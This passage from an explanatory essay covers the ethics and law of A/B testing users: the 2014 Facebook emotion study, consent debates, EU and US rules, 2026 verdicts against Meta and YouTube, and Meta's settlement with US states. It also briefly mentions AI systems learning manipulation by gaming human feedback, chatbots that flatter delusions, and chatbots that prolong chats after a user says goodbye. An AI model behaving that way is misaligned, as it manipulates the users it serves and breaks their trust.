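A second objection is that engagement already measures value, because people come back to what helps them. They often do, and a company would be foolish to ignore engagement. But Kirk and colleagues found that attachment grew while enjoyment declined, and many people who left Facebook for a month used it less afterwards, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. If use closely tracked value, Claude's heaviest users should be noticeably better off than its lightest, but Anthropic found almost no relationship between how much people used Claude and how well off they were. That result counts equally against the claim that heavy use is generally harmful. A company that believes its extra engagement reflects value can test this by asking a random sample of users from both test groups, a week later, whether they were glad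 of the time they spent.

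## When a test needs consent, review or a legal check

The language-learning company can use a limit on harm to wellbeing to decide whether to release its new reminders, but only after thousands of learners have received them in a test. Before the test, the company has to decide whether it may try the reminders on people who never agreed to take part. Facebook's study of its users' emotions, published in 2014, set off a public dispute over this question.

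### The 2014 Facebook emotion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used it in English. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock describe the study in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). It consisted of two experiments:

- In one, Facebook left out some of the friends' posts that contained a positive word. In the other, it left out some that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being missing each time the feed loaded.
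- Each experiment had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.
- Software then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes 40,000 people per group by the sample-size rule, and Facebook had about 155,000 per group.

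The study is better evidence about language than about mood. Counting words doesn't distinguish "happy" from "not happy", and people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different. Facebook also didn't check whether people with depression reacted more strongly.

Most critics objected to the lack of consent, not the size of the effect. The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. In research ethics, informed consent means people know what a study involves and can refuse, but these users didn't know the experiment existed. Forbes reported that Facebook had added the word "research" to the relevant part of the policy four months after the experiment.

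US rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, did not bind Facebook because they cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and Facebook paid for this study itself. The rules also define research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge, so a test that only helps a company choose a subject line usually falls outside them. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its review board did not need to approve the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. The law professor James Grimmelmann argued that a Maryland law extending the federal rules to private research did apply, but most states have no such law.

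A review board might well have allowed the study. Federal rules let a board waive consent if the research meets certain conditions, including that the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. But no independent person had asked whether the study met those conditions, or whether Facebook should tell people afterwards. In October 2014 Facebook announced an internal review process, with closer review for research on particular age groups or on personal subjects such as emotions. Outsiders could not see which proposals Facebook rejected.

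### The case for testing without consent

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues that critics of such tests should be more concerned about untested changes. If Facebook had reduced the number of negative posts for everyone, few people would have called it an experiment. But the change would have affected far more users, and without a control group or records, nobody would have learned what it did to them.

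In *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants on how people judge a randomized experiment compared with the policies it tests. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent infections. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, and others read that the director hung them on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other and would adopt whichever saved more lives. People often rated the experiment as inappropriate even though they found both policies acceptable.

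The same pattern appeared across topics from poverty relief to self-driving cars, and it was no weaker among people with more education or scientific knowledge. This was partly because some people thought consent was necessary to impose a policy on half a population but not on all of it, and others assumed that experts already knew what worked.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, dispute that people dislike experiments in themselves. In their studies, people found a corporate experiment about as acceptable as the least acceptable version it tested. Heck, Chabris and colleagues replied in *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare* (2020) that many people reject an experiment even when they approve of both versions. Both results suggest that a reviewer should examine the least acceptable version most closely.

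Asking for consent to every test would be impractical. A company with 10,000 tests a year would overwhelm its users with requests, and those who agreed would differ from those who refused, so the results might not apply to everyone. If a test compares two accurate headlines for a Spanish course, a general notice that the company runs tests should be enough.

### Where this defence stops

Meyer's argument holds only if the company could acceptably give either version to everyone. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid revealed that it had told some pairs of users that they were a 90% match when its own formula put them at 30%. A dating site could not acceptably lie to all its users about their matches, so comparing the lie with the truth does not make the lie acceptable. Testing a false deadline in a subject line is unacceptable for the same reason.

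The argument is also weaker when a company already believes a safeguard works. TikTok's holdout, for example, did not compare two policies the company thought were equally good.

However, a safeguard that a company believes in may not work. The celebrity clips that told Chinese viewers to go to bed increased late-night use, so a rule against ever withholding a safeguard would leave some bad ones in place. A company can test safeguards by comparing two of them, or by randomising the order of a rollout that has to be gradual anyway. If it still needs a holdout group that goes without the safeguard, it should keep the group small and the test brief.

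The expected harm from a holdout is the number of people in it multiplied by its length and by the risk the safeguard would have removed. Suppose the safeguard would prevent one severe event per million users per month. Withholding it from 15 million people for six months would lead to about 90 extra events, while withholding it from 150,000 people for one month would lead to 0.15. A team can justify the larger holdout only if the safety question requires it, because people shouldn't bear that risk to help a company measure engagement more precisely.

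Children can't give informed consent on their own. For studies under the Common Rule, US researchers normally need a parent's permission and, where the child is old enough, the child's agreement. Leaving children out of every test also has a drawback, since a reminder that helps adults may annoy teenagers or do nothing for them. A sensible order is to test on adults first and then, with permission and added protections, on older teenagers.

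When a team can foresee severe harm, users' consent isn't enough to justify a test. If staff suspect that a warmer chatbot will agree with people's delusions, they can give it difficult prompts offline before any user sees it. An A/B test would expose people in a crisis to the suspected fault to count how many it affected.

The following scheme goes further than the law generally requires.

| Test | Consent | Review |
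|---|---|---|
| Two accurate headlines for the same course | General notice | Short checklist |
| A change meant to affect mood, attachment or beliefs | Ask first if possible; otherwise tell people afterwards | Someone outside the product team |
| Withholding a safeguard thought to work | Ask adults first, and leave children out | Full review, including smaller alternatives |
| A new feature for teenagers with some risk | Parent's permission and the teenager's agreement | Full review, after a test on adults |
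| A version likely to cause severe harm | Consent is not enough | Offline testing only |

### European Union law

The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms, except small ones, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified. A language company that emails its own customers would probably fall outside this rule, but EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive sales practices by any trader.

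Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks of their design, including risks to children and to mental wellbeing. They must do this every year and before they deploy a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Giving such a function to 1% of users arguably counts as deploying it, so it is safer to do the assessment before the A/B test.

These assessments are useful only if they include what the company has measured. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design* summarises a comparison of Meta's and TikTok's EU disclosures with internal documents from US lawsuits. The comparison found a consistent gap between the companies' public claims about safety and their own data on risks and how well their protections worked.

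The Commission has also used the Act against addictive design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night. TikTok called the findings false and without merit. The findings do not establish a breach, because TikTok can respond before any final decision. Testing teams can still learn from them which numbers a regulator may ask for.

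Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in such a way. The Commission's guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques during training that its developer never planned, including by gaming human feedback. A company therefore can't assume it complies just because nobody told the model to manipulate people. Still, the threshold of significant harm is high, and a subject line that gets a few extra clicks by worrying people about losing a streak would seldom reach it.

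The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with deceptive and addictive design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies have no duties under it as of December 2026.

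### United States law and bills

No general federal law requires consent for an ordinary A/B test, but companies still have to obey the law on deceptive practices. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion under that law over its Prime pages.

The DETOUR Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2019, would regulate experiments directly, but it has not become law. As introduced, it would require online services with more than 100 million users a month to get each user's informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. An independent review board would have to approve the research, and the services would have to tell users regularly about the experiments they had been in.

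The bill would have covered the Facebook emotion study, but it defines behavioural research so broadly that it might also cover a test of two headline wordings. Each company would choose its own board but would have to register it with the FTC. A company could also avoid the consent rule by giving an untested change to everyone, which is the problem Meyer identified. The bill's separate ban on manipulative interfaces would prohibit some of those changes, but not ones that harmed people without deceiving them.

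Two bills on children would apply to the product itself, whether or not the company tested it. Carville reports that the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act in June 2026. It contains most of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act and rules for AI chatbots and video games. The House left out the Senate bill's duty of care because of concerns about free speech. That duty would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety, depression and compulsive use.

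On 5 August, a Senate committee advanced its own bill, which includes the duty of care. Both chambers would have to pass the same text before it could become law. Senator Blackburn, who co-wrote the Senate bill, told Carville that a duty of care would help prevent experiments like TikTok's. Such a duty would probably make a company think harder about withholding a safeguard from teenagers. It might also make a company reluctant to measure harm at all, since a test that found harm could become evidence in court.

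States have moved faster on companion chatbots. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways to increase engagement, but legislators removed that part. New York has required regular reminders and a procedure for suicidal users since November 2025.

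Washington State passed a law in 2026 that bars manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors, starting in January 2027. Hinting at "one more thing" after a user says goodbye would likely count as such a technique, so a company should check how the chatbot version that won its A/B test responds to goodbyes before releasing it.

### The 2026 verdicts against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. Her addiction to social media began in childhood, she said, and made her mental health worse. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. According to Good Morning America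 (2026), Meta's share was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

Both companies reject the verdict. In Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), Meta says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google says the case misunderstands its YouTube service, which it calls a streaming platform rather than a social media site. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and both companies appealed in July. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with Kaley before the trial.

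The sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. The verdict concerns one person's history, so it doesn't contradict the small average effects that researchers have found when people give up Facebook or Instagram.

The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. In August a judge added $567 million for a five-year fund to repair the damage, bringing the total to nearly $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). The judge refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms. Jury selection for another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media*.

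### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, eight days into the federal trial in California, Meta settled with most US states. The states had accused the company of using features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers and of misleading the public about the risks. The judge entered the consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

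News reports give different totals because Meta made two agreements. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas. The total is about $18 billion over ten years.

Meta (2026) says only about $12.7 billion of this is certain. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Meta has publicly urged both companies to join, although this would cost Meta more money and tighten its own limits. Their joining would also stop teenagers from moving to a rival app when their time runs out.

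Most of the terms concern default settings for users under 18:

| Feature | New setting | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on Facebook and Instagram combined | Two hours, excluding direct messages | A parent |
| Use between midnight and 6 a.m. | Blocked, except direct messages | A parent |
| Notifications in school hours | Muted, with exceptions for messages and safety alerts | Muted by default |
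| Reminders | After every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | – |
| Feed without personalised ranking | Available as an option | The teenager, or a parent who requires it |
| Autoplay | Can be switched off | The teenager, or a parent who requires it |

If YouTube and TikTok join, the daily limit will fall to one hour per app and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that notifications will stop overnight and that Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Most terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block last only five unless the other companies join.

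The settlement requires protective defaults like the one Instagram's managers rejected for Take a Break. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that often fewer than 2% of minors used optional safety tools, and that Meta correctly predicted 99% of teenagers would not turn on its break reminders. By the same reasoning, few teenagers will have a feed without personalised ranking, or have autoplay turned off, unless their parents change those settings for them.

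The summaries from Meta and the Attorney General's Office describe no limit on A/B tests of minors and no rule about which success metrics Meta may use. They describe an independent auditor who will report on compliance every year for five years. The Attorney General's Office says the auditor will have broad access to information. That access could be valuable if it includes test results. Meta also says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers have harmful experiences, and that an independent foundation will study their wellbeing using data from users who consent.

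Without a limit on which metrics a company can test for, defaults can weaken over time. A company could test several wordings of the screen where parents lift the time limit and keep the one that gets the most parents to lift it. If one wording led 5% of parents to lift the limit and another led 20%, the second would score higher on time spent, and the default would formally still be in place. The settlement bans misleading statements about safety features, but a wording can persuade parents without misleading them.

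The two-hour limit also leaves the feed's ranking largely unchanged during those two hours. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook employee who testified for the states, compared it to letting people smoke as much as they like for two hours a day. "It doesn't make the cigarettes any safer," he said in Information Age's *Meta settles social media addiction trial for $25bn* (2026; the figure is in Australian dollars). The comparison is a little unfair, because the night block protects sleep whatever the feed contains, and Meta has less reason to prolong a session when the user's time is nearly up. But selecting for a metric such as the number of days users return could still make the feed more compulsive.

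Meta admits no wrongdoing in its announcement. It presents the terms as a continuation of earlier work for parents and teenagers and says it is proud of its record. The case ended before a verdict, so no jury decided whether the states' accusations were true.

### Questions for a reviewer

No committee can study 10,000 tests a year. But if every team answers a short form and 2% of the answers raise a concern, a full review has to cover about four tests a week. The reviewer, like the people who can stop a release, should have no bonus tied to engagement, and should ask these questions before any user sees a variant:

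1. **Would the company give the worst variant to everyone and tell them about it?** If not, it should drop that variant.
2. **What does the team not know?** If staff already think one version is safer, they need a reason for giving anyone the other.
3. **Who could be badly hurt, and how?** "Nobody" is a poor answer for a chatbot used by people in distress. The team should name the groups it considered and show the results of offline tests.
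4. **Will the test include minors?** Birth dates are unreliable because some teenagers enter an adult one. The reviewer should ask how the team will find them and whether a test on adults would answer the question.
5. **What determined the number of people and the length of the test?** A holdout from a safeguard should be no larger than the safety question requires.
6. **How could the success metric rise while users lose?** For a payment page, the answer might be accidental sign-ups. For a chatbot, it might be messages after a goodbye.
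7. **What result would stop the test early, and who is watching for it?** The team needs a number, a named person and a way to restore the old version the same day.
8. **Can the team ask people first?** If asking would spoil the result, it should plan how to tell them afterwards and let them leave future tests of that kind.
9. **Which rules apply where the users live?** A chatbot for Californian teenagers needs the reminders that state law requires in every variant, including the control version. A very large platform in the EU may need a risk assessment first.
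10. **What will the company keep and disclose?** According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children* (2026), the senators also asked TikTok whether it had assessed the risks before its holdout. A company should be able to answer that question from a file it started before the test.
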